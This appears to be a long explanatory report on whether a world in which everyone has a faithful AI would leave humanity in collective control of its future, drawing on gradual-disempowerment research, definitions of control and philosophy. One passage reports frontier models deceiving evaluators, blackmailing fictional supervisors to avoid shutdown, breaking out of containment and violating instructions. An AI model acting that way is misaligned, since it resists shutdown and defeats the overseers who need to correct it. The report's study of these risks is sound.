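# If everyone controls their own AI, does humanity control its future?

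## Faithful AIs and the question they leave open

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of it concerns one system and the person or company that uses it. If this work succeeded, and every person and organization had an AI that faithfully did what its owner wanted, would humanity as a whole control its future?

In an imagined city some years from now, a nurse has an AI that pays her bills, looks for better shifts and argues with her insurer. The insurer has an AI that sets premiums and argues back, the hospital has one that draws up the rosters, and the health ministry has one that drafts the budget. Each AI does what its owner tells it. Over ten years, the hospital employs fewer and fewer nurses, the insurer's premiums come to depend on data that no person reads, and the ministry's budget follows forecasts that no official could reproduce. Each step was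 somebody's sensible instruction, but nobody ordered the overall result. One could say that nobody is steering the city, or that its inhabitants are, since every AI in it takes orders from one of them or from an organization they run.

Early versions of such assistants already exist. A personal AI agent, as Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, takes an objective from its user, plans the steps and carries them out in other applications. An agent asked to prepare a business trip can check the flight emails, find gaps in the calendar, look up transport and write a schedule. OpenAI introduced agents called Dots on September 29, 2026. According to Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, each Dot has a cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and can keep working after its user closes the session. Dots and Meta's agent, Muse, can reach a user's emails,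 logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) describes specialist Dots for organizations, with their own credentials and access to company systems. OpenAI is testing these in procurement, invoice processing and commercial contracting. It advises users to review consequential work, because Dots can make mistakes.

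### Principals, alignment and delegation

An AI's *principal*, also called its owner, is the person or organization it acts for. "Principal" comes from law and economics, where it means someone who engages an agent, such as a client who hires a lawyer.

An AI has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. Paul Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defined "alignment" this way in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018). He asks the reader to imagine a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer, H, wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or guess wrongly about H's tastes, and still be aligned. In his example, an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to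 do what H wanted. Better information about H would make the AI more useful without making it more aligned.

The definition is deliberately narrow. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and Christiano leaves working out which thing is right to others. He also admits that "what H wants" is hard to pin down, and it can only get harder when H is a ministry with ten thousand employees. More important for the city, the definition relates one AI to one operator and leaves out everyone else, so the hospital's AI can satisfy it completely on the day the nurse loses her job.

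*Delegation* is handing a decision or task to an AI with less human review than before. It comes in degrees. Shivam, citing Meta, reports that Muse can return to its user when a task needs approval. A user who starts approving these requests without reading them has delegated more, without changing any settings.

Large-scale delegation to AI may be hard to reverse. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan 2021), Christiano gave two reasons. First, if nothing else gets work done as efficiently, people have no good way to opt out, and opting out together might be a very hard coordination problem. Second, in a world of, say, 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, systems with their own aims could stop anyone from reversing the arrangement. Intent alignment addresses the second problem, since a faithful AI would hand its work back to a principal who asked for it. But it doesn't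 make the alternatives as efficient, so a hospital that went back to human schedulers would still have higher costs than one that kept using AI.

A *personal AI representative* is an intent-aligned AI that advises, negotiates and acts for one principal. Today's agents mostly run errands, but a representative would also warn the nurse of future problems, such as a clause in her contract that will hurt her in three years, and settle terms with the representatives of other people and organizations.

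### Four terms from economics

Economists have terms for situations where people pursue their own interests competently and still get a poor result collectively. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, such as the smoke from a neighbor's wood stove. In a *collective action problem*, each party makes the best choice given what the others do, but all of them end up worse off than they would under another combination of choices. In a noisy restaurant, for example, every table talks louder to be heard over the rest, until the whole room is shouting and nobody hears any better. A *public good* benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the way home even for a household that refused to chip in.

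An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Two children reach such an outcome when they trade food from their lunch boxes until no further trade would please them both. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still be unfair. If one child has both lunches and wants every bite, the outcome is efficient even though the other goes hungry, because sharing any food would make the first child worse off.

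In all of these cases, the AIs obey their owners. An AI told to heat a house as cheaply as possible will light the stove on a still evening, and the smoke will make the neighbor cough. The neighbor's AI might offer to pay the owner not to light it, and the diners' AIs might arrange for everyone in the room to speak more quietly. Researchers disagree in large part about how many of these problems such bargains could solve.

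### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released a paper called "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025. A version followed at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), under a blunter title. There Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, set their scenario against the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. The argument consists of six claims:

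1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems shape humanity's future, and at present they serve people fairly well. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. One is explicit human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
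4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the next. A company can turn economic power into political influence, and then use the influence to gain more economic power.
6. If several systems drift at once, people are likely to end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. At the extreme they could no longer secure their own survival.

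Kulveit and colleagues use "aligned" in a second sense, calling a societal system aligned when its incentives broadly lead to outcomes that people prefer. Christiano's definition cannot apply to an economy, because an economy is not trying to do anything. An economy full of intent-aligned AIs could in principle be badly aligned in this second sense.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit alignment. People exercise explicit control when they vote out a government or stop buying a product. Implicit alignment works without anyone intending it. Kulveit told CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that states need their citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the army. A government that ruins its population loses revenue and recruits, which gives it some reason to treat people tolerably even where elections are weak. If machines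 do the work and the fighting, that reason disappears, even if the constitution stays the same.

Kulveit drew a comparison with oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that explicit institutions can hold when the state has another source of income. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its people's work, so its example doesn't fully test whether institutions would hold in a state that needs neither.

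Competition could pressure people into letting the replacement happen. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose chief executive knows the workers' families and would rather keep the staff. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the chief executive has to buy robots too or go out of business. The robots at both firms do exactly what their owners ask.

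Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on decision-makers in government and culture, and they doubt that noticing it would be enough. Voters might use the state to protect their place in the economy, for instance. The companies that gain from replacing people would then have a reason to spend part of their gains on shaping policy and public opinion, and they would have more money to do it with each year. This is an example of the fifth claim, and it makes the scenario more than a forecast about jobs, because the tools people would use to fix one system depend on the others working well.

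In the lay summary of *Position* on the ICML site, the six researchers write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient." A designer is typically a company such as OpenAI or Meta, and an AI that carries out its designer's intentions serves its user only as far as the designer wishes. The nurse's AI, in the city above, serves the nurse, so the sentence does not settle what would happen if everyone had a representative of their own. The paper even recommends building AI delegates that can advocate for people with high fidelity, as one of its co-authors recalls in a later post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*.

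The position paper argues from incentives and reports no experiment. How convincing it is depends largely on how much one thinks states and markets behave decently because they need people. The lay summary attributes nearly all of their decent behavior to this need, saying that the alignment of societal systems has been stable "only because" human participation was necessary. A reader who attributes more of it to constitutions, courts and habits of self-government will expect a slower drift, or one that stops.

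### The assumption of universal faithful AI

In the rest of this report, we assume that intent alignment works and is widely available, so any person, firm or government can have an AI that tries to do what they want.

It is generous to assume that every AI is faithful, since this isn't true today and may never be. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, mentions reports of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) violating their instructions during testing and in some cases breaking out of containment to hack into real companies. In controlled simulations, models have reportedly tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down.

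The assumption that AIs are faithful is still worth granting because it separates two ways of losing control. Machines might pursue aims that their owners do not share. Or they might do everything their owners ask, and the combined effect of those requests might be a future that few people would have chosen. Jay Chooi, who founded a company that measures the capabilities of AI-driven robots, had the second in mind when he told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". If some machines disobey, one can blame any bad outcome on them. If all of them obey, the question is whether people would keep control of their common future, and the answer has practical consequences. If they would, the remaining work is to make alignment succeed and to spread its benefits. If they would not, then even complete success in the laboratories would leave a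 problem that making a single AI more obedient does not address.

The assumption that everyone has a faithful AI should cover organizations as well as individuals. Anyone who assumes that only individuals have faithful AIs would have to explain how individuals gained a power that corporations and states did not. This question is explicit in the post on representatives and implicit in the line of argument Kulveit co-authored.

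Under this assumption, AIs can still be unequal, since a large company can pay for a stronger model and run it for longer than a nurse can. They can also fail, because intent alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. The assumption doesn't change the principals, who still have the same quarrels.

Researchers disagree on whether such AIs would be enough. The post on individual AI representatives concludes that they would help a little but would not solve gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good and even increase people's effective control.

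## What it means for a group to control an outcome

People who fear delegation to AI and people who welcome it could both be right if they mean different things by "control". A nurse whose AI finds her better shifts has more control over her week, but her city may not have more control over its hospitals. To find out whether it does, we need a definition of control that applies to groups as well as individuals.

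### Control for one principal

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that even long discussions of losing control to AI rarely establish what control is. It defines people as in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people don't control an inevitable outcome such as the sunrise, even if they want it. They also don't control an outcome they get by luck, such as winning the lottery.

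An office manager who wants to keep a room at 20°C must be able to pick that goal and change it later. Her heating needs a working *control loop*, meaning it senses the temperature, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. It also needs enough capacity for whatever the weather brings. A boiler too weak for a blizzard would fail, as would a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues call this capacity *requisite variety*, a term from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. Finally, the parts of the system must not work against one another, as they would if a colleague kept opening the windows.

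Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level of detail. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, but it leaves the steering to its drivers. Similarly, Chin and colleagues argue, people can keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling AI systems. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if fake evidence made with AI swamped the courts, judges would find it harder to reach sound verdicts.

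*Individual control* is a less demanding condition, which a principal meets when their AI acts as they wish, whatever the others do. It covers the AI's actions but not their results. The nurse's AI might bid for every good shift exactly as she asked and lose them all to her colleagues' AIs. She would then have individual control, but by Chin and colleagues' definition she would not control her shifts.

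### Control for a group

Some notation helps to keep the group's position apart from its members'. Suppose there are n principals. Principal i takes action aᵢ, and s stands for circumstances that none of them chose, such as the weather. The outcome x depends on all of these together:

x = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, s)

Individual control is a condition on a single aᵢ, namely that it is the action principal i wants. It places no condition on x.

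A group has *joint power* over an outcome if some combination of its members' actions a₁, …, aₙ would bring it about in the circumstances. Nobody has to know the combination or be able to arrange it. Humanity has joint power over an enormous range of outcomes, including a day on which nobody lies.

*Collective control* requires joint power and a way of using it. The group needs a procedure that turns its members' views into a decision d, and a method for getting from d to a combination of actions for which f(a₁, …, aₙ, s) = d. The method has to work in most circumstances the group is likely to face, and for more than one d, including a decision to undo the last one. A group that can get only one outcome doesn't control it, just as people who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise. This assumes that a group's conflicting views can yield a coherent decision, which is not guaranteed.

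If 3,000 commuters all drive up to a bridge at 8:00 and the bridge carries 2,000 cars an hour, the last driver gets across at 9:30, after an hour and a half in the queue. Each driver has individual control, because their car goes where they steer it. Together they also have joint power over the queue. If each driver arrived at the time they now cross, nobody would have to wait and everyone would cross at the same time as before. But they have no way to settle who comes when. They would have collective control of the queue if they could vote in a system of bookable slots, and vote it out again if it worked badly. They would also have it if their AIs could agree on slots, keep to the agreement and change it when the drivers wanted.

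Like the delivery company, the commuters could control the result without steering every car. A toll that peaked at 8:00 might be enough. Strict rules would leave members fewer ways to respond to surprises, which Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between alignment and variety. For example, a driver held to a 9:20 slot could not leave at 8:15 to help a sick child.

### Losing control of an AI

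Most current definitions of "loss of control" concern people's control over AI systems rather than over outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes. It covers cases where general-purpose AI is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The previous edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", so the new definition is more explicit that people might regain control at extreme cost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes alongside the older wording, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

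Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions like these and found no consensus, particularly on whether loss of control is permanent. They proposed three degrees of loss, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

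If every AI is faithful, each is under its owner's control, so none operates outside of anyone's control. By the wording of the 2026 definition, there is therefore no loss of control in the nurse's city, whatever happens to the nurses. The concept of *passive* loss of control describes the city better. Uuk and colleagues, who exclude it from their study, describe it as people handing important decisions to AI, out of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee. An insurer whose premiums depend on data that no person reads would be an example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes passively ceding control in its definition, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, describes a loss that can accumulate through drift, dependency and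 the displacement of people.

Even passive loss of control refers to people who have stopped overseeing their machines. The commuters at the bridge could read every line of their cars' logs and still be just as late for work, so a definition of control over AI systems, however broad, will not cover cases like theirs.

### Four tests for humanity

A claim that humanity is in control of its future could mean at least four things.

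Under a *unanimity test*, humanity is in control if whatever all humans wanted would happen. The result depends a lot on what "wanted" means. All 3,000 commuters want the queue gone, yet it forms every morning. If wanting includes being ready to play one's part in a known plan, the queue would disappear, but then the test measures little more than joint power. It is also the only test under which humanity would count as being in control because of an agreement that nobody has any way to organize. The test doesn't apply once a single person disagrees.

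Under a *majority test*, humanity is in control if whatever a majority chose through existing procedures would happen. A decision can pass this test even if billions of people oppose it or nobody can later reverse it. The test is easier to apply to a nation than to humanity, because there are no worldwide votes. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. Humanity does have the United Nations and treaties between governments, but a government can sign a treaty that most of its people have never heard of.

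Under a *reversal test*, people have to be able to notice a bad course and reverse it in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the course becomes irreversible

People who ended up in their situation without choosing it can pass the test if they can still get out. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example. People found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, the bans took effect, and the layer is slowly recovering. So humanity can pass without a designed control loop, at least on one problem. But the test covers only escape from bad courses, so a population that could stop any disaster but never build anything new together would still pass.

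A group passes a *match test* if outcomes match what its people want, so a population with good luck and no influence would pass. Unlike the other three tests, the match test doesn't consider what would happen if people made a different choice. It doesn't test control as Chin and colleagues define it, since it would imply that everyone who wants the sun to rise controls the sunrise.

The tests give different answers in four awkward cases:

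| Case | Unanimity | Majority | Reversal | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Passes if everyone follows a plan | Passes if voters can bring in slots | Passes for tomorrow's jam | Fails |
| Stock-market crash | No answer, since some traders profit | Passes only through rules made earlier | People can halt it but not undo it | Fails for most investors |
| Benevolent AI administrator | Passes while it stays benevolent | Passes if votes bind it | Passes if people can dismiss it | Passes |
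| Data center that a majority wants closed | No answer, since the owner objects | Passes, slowly | Depends on the deadline | Fails while it stays open |

### Crashes, administrators and data centers

A traffic jam returns every morning, so commuters get many chances to fix it, but a market crash can be over in an afternoon. Each investor sells to avoid a larger loss, and each sale lowers the price and alarms the next investor. At least when the panic rests on a false rumor, the price would not fall if nobody sold, so investors have joint power over it. If a bank really has lost its customers' money, then in those circumstances, s, investors cannot restore its shares to last week's value by refusing to sell.

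Programs that follow their owners' rules can produce the same kind of spiral. Chin and colleagues describe two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million, which made it impossible to sell. The danger is greater with trading AIs if many run on the same few models and rush to sell at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies had 88 percent of the business market for language model access through programming interfaces.

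People's control over a stock market crash comes from what they decided beforehand, because no legislature can meet quickly enough to stop one. For example, US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The pause gives investors time to think, but it doesn't reverse their losses.

Suppose the nurse's city hands its hospitals, insurance and budget to an AI administrator that studies what residents want and gives it to them. The city passes the match test, perhaps more easily than it did under an elected council. It also passes the unanimity test, because the administrator would grant any wish that everyone shared. One could argue that the residents are in control just as the office manager is, since she doesn't approve each change her thermostat makes either.

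But the manager can turn the dial, and residents who can overrule or dismiss the administrator are in much the same position, however much they delegate. If they can't, their good fortune depends on the administrator continuing to care what they want, and they have no remedy if it stops. Uuk and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, use the term *delegated control* for an AI that acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for commands. Yampolskiy considers handing over decisions completely in this way a loss of control.

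The data center is harder to judge. People who form a majority in an opinion poll can close it only by electing legislators who agree with them and who then pass a law that survives the courts. If enough voters care, they can probably do it. The majority test allows for slow procedures, and earlier majorities may have adopted these to protect owners from hasty votes. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about the United Nations and international treaties, where slowness may be "a feature rather than a bug".

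A nation passes the reversal test only if it can act in time. Suppose that the law takes two years to pass and the company needs one month to move its AI model abroad. The nation can then close the building, but it can't stop what people objected to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, and that firms can relocate to avoid stricter rules. A fast-moving AI could therefore make a nation fail the reversal test by leaving its institutions too little time to act, even if they work as well as before.

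### Welfare and legitimacy

Control is different from *welfare*, meaning how well people's lives go, though people often confuse the two. A group in full control of its affairs can choose a ruinous war. People can also lose control without being harmed, as when a thermostat breaks on a mild day. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control need not do damage, particularly when it happens at a low level and people can still reach their higher goals. Someone who cares only about welfare has no reason to object to the benevolent administrator, except that it might not stay benevolent.

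Control also differs from *legitimacy*, which is whether those who decide have the right to decide for the others. A military junta can have an excellent control loop. If it notices unrest early, agrees on a response and changes course when the response fails, its members collectively control the country and everyone else has very little control. Chin and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a government tightens its control by restricting its citizens' speech. Conversely, a constitutional court that protects a minority takes some control away from the majority, and many people would call the resulting government more legitimate.

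If the nurse's city voted fairly to hand its budget to the administrator for four years, the arrangement would be legitimate and the residents would keep control, because they could take the budget back. A fair vote to hand it over forever might also be legitimate, at least for those who took part, and the hospitals might be excellent. But the residents would no longer control the budget, and their children would never have had a vote on it.

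## The step from "each" to "all"

If every AI obeys someone, it can seem obvious that people will decide where the world goes. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Every AI does what some human wants, or what an organization that humans run wants.
2. Humans and their AIs together make all the decisions that shape the future.
3. So some human, or some group of humans running an organization, controls each of those decisions.
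4. So humans control the future.

Step 1 is the assumption that everyone has a faithful AI. Step 2 is plausible as long as no AI acts on its own account, because the other nonhuman things that shape the future, such as storms and viruses, don't decide anything. Step 3 follows from the first two, though there is some doubt about who really controls a large ministry.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. In step 3, we consider the decisions (the actions aᵢ) one at a time and find a human behind each, usually a different one. Step 4 is about everyone together and the result of all their decisions (the outcome x).

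A statement about a group is *distributive* if it is true of each member, as in "the fans bought tickets," and *collective* if it is true only of the members together, as in "the fans filled the stadium." Step 3 is about humans in the distributive sense and step 4 in the collective sense, but the word "humans" makes this change easy to miss.

### The fallacy of composition

We can sometimes infer that what is true of each part is true of the whole. If every part of a machine weighs something, so does the machine. But a spectator who stands up to see better gains nothing if everyone else stands too. Philosophers call the faulty inference from parts to whole the *fallacy of composition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it together with the fallacy of division, the faulty inference from whole to parts.

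In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property carries over between parts and whole only if it is absolute and does not depend on how the parts fit together. A property is relative rather than absolute if it depends on a standard, as "heavy" does when a heavy bag means one that is heavy for a bag.

| | Independent of structure | Dependent on structure |
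|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Wooden: carries over | Triangular: does not |
| Relative | Light: does not | World-class: does not |

Four triangles can make a larger triangle or a rectangle, depending on their arrangement. A farm machine made only of light aluminum parts is still not a light machine, because people compare it with other machines. A soccer team of world-class players may play badly if the players don't suit one another.

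Control seems to be like "world-class" in that whether a group has it depends on the group's structure. If the commuters at the bridge could book slots and the booking system broke down, they would lose control of the queue, although each driver still controlled their own car. The standard changes too, since controlling a queue takes more than steering a car. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give an even closer example, a cabinet that can't decide because its ministers are all resolute but want different things.

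This shows that step 3 is not enough to establish step 4. Step 4 could still be true, just as four triangles sometimes do make a triangle. Pessimists commit the same fallacy if they argue that humanity can't steer because no individual can. Fallacy Files' *Composition* gives the example of the human body, which is visible although its cells are too small to see. Similarly, votes together elect a president although no single vote does.

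The label may not explain much by itself. Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, argues that it covers several kinds of argument that share no distinctive error, and that the mistake amounts to oversimplification. If he is right, a critic of step 4 has to say what the argument leaves out, not just name the fallacy.

### Cohen's locked room

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes ten people in a locked room with one door and one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door will let only one person out before it closes for good. Nobody leaves. Each of the ten is free to go, since no one would stop them, but the ten are not free to go together.

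Defenders of capitalism sometimes say that workers are free because any of them can rise out of the working class. Cohen replied that even if any one worker can leave, they can't all leave, so the class is still collectively unfree. In *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, a critical discussion of Cohen, Ehring (2020) notes that on this analysis workers need not be coerced in the distributive sense, although they are in the collective sense.

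If each prisoner had a personal AI representative, the ten AIs could agree to draw lots for the key, and they might even do it fairly, but no agreement could get a second person out unless somebody rebuilt the door. The prisoners lack the joint power to get everyone out, so they are worse off than the commuters, who have joint power and lack only a way to coordinate.

Something like this could happen to the nurses in the imagined city. Suppose the hospital keeps one job for a person supervising the AI that draws up the rosters, and 500 nurses could each qualify for it. Every nurse's AI could truthfully tell her that she will get the job if she applies first, but the advice can't work for all 500 because only one of them can be first.

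Not every such limit is a loss, however. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt discusses the philosopher John Gray's objection that a telephone network can't carry calls from all its subscribers at once, yet nobody thinks of them as unfree. Schmidt answers that the prisoners have power over one another. Any of them can walk out and trap the other nine, who could not undo or punish this. A subscriber loses a call only if very many others happen to ring at the same moment, and they rarely act as a group.

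Schmidt draws on *republican* theories of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, each prisoner is less free than someone in a room with an ordinary door. Schmidt can therefore say that the group has less freedom while treating collective freedom as only the sum of the members' freedom.

If the same move worked for control, the aggregation gap would just be many people each having too little power, and we wouldn't need a separate notion of collective control. The move probably works for the nurse and her insurer, because the insurer has real power over her. It works less well at the bridge. No driver has much power over another, so by Schmidt's own reasoning about telephones the queue hardly makes anyone less free, but the commuters still can't get a result that all of them would choose.

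### Defending the inference

An argument can leave out a premise without being a bad argument. Edwards (1968), in *Composition and the Cosmological Argument*, takes up a debate that William Rowe's paper "The Fallacy of Composition" had opened in the journal *Mind* in 1962. Richard Cole had answered that arguments from parts to wholes are really valid arguments with an unstated and usually doubtful premise. Compare two of them:

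- If all the parts of a chair are a certain color, the chair is that color. The parts of this chair are brown, so the chair is brown.
- If all the parts of a machine weigh exactly one pound, the machine weighs exactly one pound. The parts of this machine weigh exactly one pound, so the machine does too.

Both arguments have the same valid form, but the second fails because its first premise is false. Edwards thinks Rowe would perhaps have called such premises true or false by definition, but Edwards is content to let experience settle whether they are true.

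Edwards used this to defend an old argument for the existence of God, which reasons that nature as a whole must have an outside cause because all its parts do. He accepted the premise linking parts to whole but doubted the claim about the parts, since nobody knows whether everything in nature had an outside cause. With AI, the linking premise is the one in doubt, since the claim about the parts is true if everyone has a faithful AI. The linking premise can't be true by definition either, because individual control is compatible with any outcome.

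A defender of step 4 could add the premise that owners would use their AIs to coordinate. A faithful AI serves all of its owner's wishes, including those about her city as well as her own bills. If the nurse wants hospitals to go on employing people, her AI should notice when thousands of separate decisions are moving hospitals away from that. It could warn her, find others who feel the same and work out an agreement with their AIs. People often fail to do this today because finding one another, bargaining and checking that promises are kept take more time than anyone has, and AIs could do much of that work quickly. On this view, the original argument only lacked a premise, and that premise may well be true.

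Trudy Govier's discussion of the fallacy in *Duets, Cartoons, And Tragedies* (2006) helps to show what the premise has to cover. Govier asks when facts about a group's members justify attributing beliefs, attitudes and decisions to the group. She considers the fallacy genuine but thinks that organization can make the inference from members to group legitimate. If an association's rules authorize a committee to decide, the committee deliberates, and the members hear of the decision and don't object, then the decision is the association's. In the same way, Canada can have a policy because it has an elected House of Commons.

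Govier treats unorganized groups as the hard case. Suppose 200,000 people protest in Paris against a law and about a hundred of them start smashing windows. We can say that the crowd opposes the law, because that's why people came. But we can't say whether it approves of the violence unless there is a predominant reaction among the protesters or someone is authorized to speak for them. Humanity is more like that crowd than like the House of Commons. Delegation also makes silence harder to interpret. She counts members' silence as consent only if they know about the decision, and the nurse may never have seen the notice that her AI read, answered and filed.

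So "owners would use their AIs to coordinate" has to stand for several premises. One set that would make the argument valid is:

1. Some combination of people's actions would bring about each of the futures they might choose, and would let them go back on an earlier choice.
2. People's conflicting wishes can produce a single decision, early enough to matter.
3. Every group keeps enough influence for the decision to be humanity's, rather than that of whoever owns the most computers.
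4. Owners would use their AIs to work out who has to do what, and could reach the necessary agreements at an acceptable cost.
5. The AIs would keep to those agreements even when an owner could gain by breaking them.
6. Enough people would go on checking the results to notice when a decision had turned out badly.

If all six were true, humanity would have collective control more or less by definition. Universal intent alignment doesn't guarantee any of them. It may even make agreements harder to keep, because an AI that does what its owner wants will break a promise when she wants it broken, unless she has some way to bind it in advance. A defender might answer that owners would want to bind their AIs, since nobody makes a deal with a partner who can back out without penalty.

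Another route avoids most of the list. Perhaps markets turn people's separate choices into results they like, without anyone having to decide on the whole. That premise would support a weaker conclusion than step 4, because humanity would pass the match test but might have no way to choose different results.

### Does alignment compose?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee hitting one in open-ended use, and that successfully aligning individual systems would still not make society safe. Only the last claim matters here, because the premise of universal faithful AI implies that the first two problems can be overcome.

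"Alignment does not compose," Großmann writes. He argues that if a single model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. Some researchers now propose a separate standard of *collective alignment* for groups of AIs. Großmann takes the need for such a standard as a sign that the guarantee for a single model didn't carry over to groups. A group that met the standard would then have to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives, so its alignment would have to be established again in that wider setting.

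"Does not compose" could mean that aligned AIs are not guaranteed to form an aligned group, or that they usually fail to. Großmann's reasoning supports only the first, weaker reading, which is all his title needs. In one of Govier's examples, a terrific tenor and a brilliant soprano may or may not sing well together. A conductor can insist on hearing them as a pair before the concert without predicting that they will be bad. The work also doesn't have to start again with ever larger groups forever, because once the group includes all of humanity and all its AIs, there is no larger society for it to deal with, although its circumstances and incentives can still change.

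The stronger reading would require evidence of how groups behave. Großmann cites several experiments on groups of AI agents but concedes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. His other examples vary in their relevance to the step from "each" to "all".

In one example, which he takes from a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, software sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the software sends still more of them. This is a real danger, but it can arise with a single police department and a single program. The loop shows that an owner can misjudge the consequences of an instruction, and a more capable AI might have warned the department about it.

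In another example, hackers are trying to break into a system built on software they don't know. Their AI explains the software's design, interprets the system's logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they make the break-in feasible. The example shows that an AI can serve its users faithfully even when this harms others, but it doesn't show how often the victims' own AIs would prevent the harm.

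His most relevant example is about public bodies that invite comments, applications or filings. Anyone could always send hundreds, but the effort kept the numbers manageable. AI removes that effort, so submissions can overwhelm a system designed for human volumes. Like the spectators who all stand up, each sender may have good reason to send more, but together they make it harder for any of them to be heard. If citizens tried to use that channel to decide what to do about AI, the second premise on the list would be in doubt.

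An agency could limit submissions or change how it reads them, provided it acted before the backlog became unmanageable. Großmann himself recommends that AI developers and institutions coordinate directly when agents flood such systems. He also wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, and for people who deploy agents to remain accountable for what those agents do. A defender of step 4 could accept all of these proposals, since they are ways to make the premises about coordination and checking true.

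## Private gains and shared losses from delegation

Each person who floods a public agency with AI-written comments gains a little attention, but the resulting delay affects everyone. Economists studying fisheries in the 1950s worked out that this arrangement leads people to overuse what they share, in this case the agency's time.

### The pasture and the fishery

The best-known version of the argument is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps everything it sells for, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra grazing does about −1 of damage, but all the herdsmen share it, so the owner bears only a fraction. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and they keep adding them until the pasture is ruined. The pasture is a *common-pool resource*: it is hard to keep people out, and what each user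 takes leaves less for the rest.

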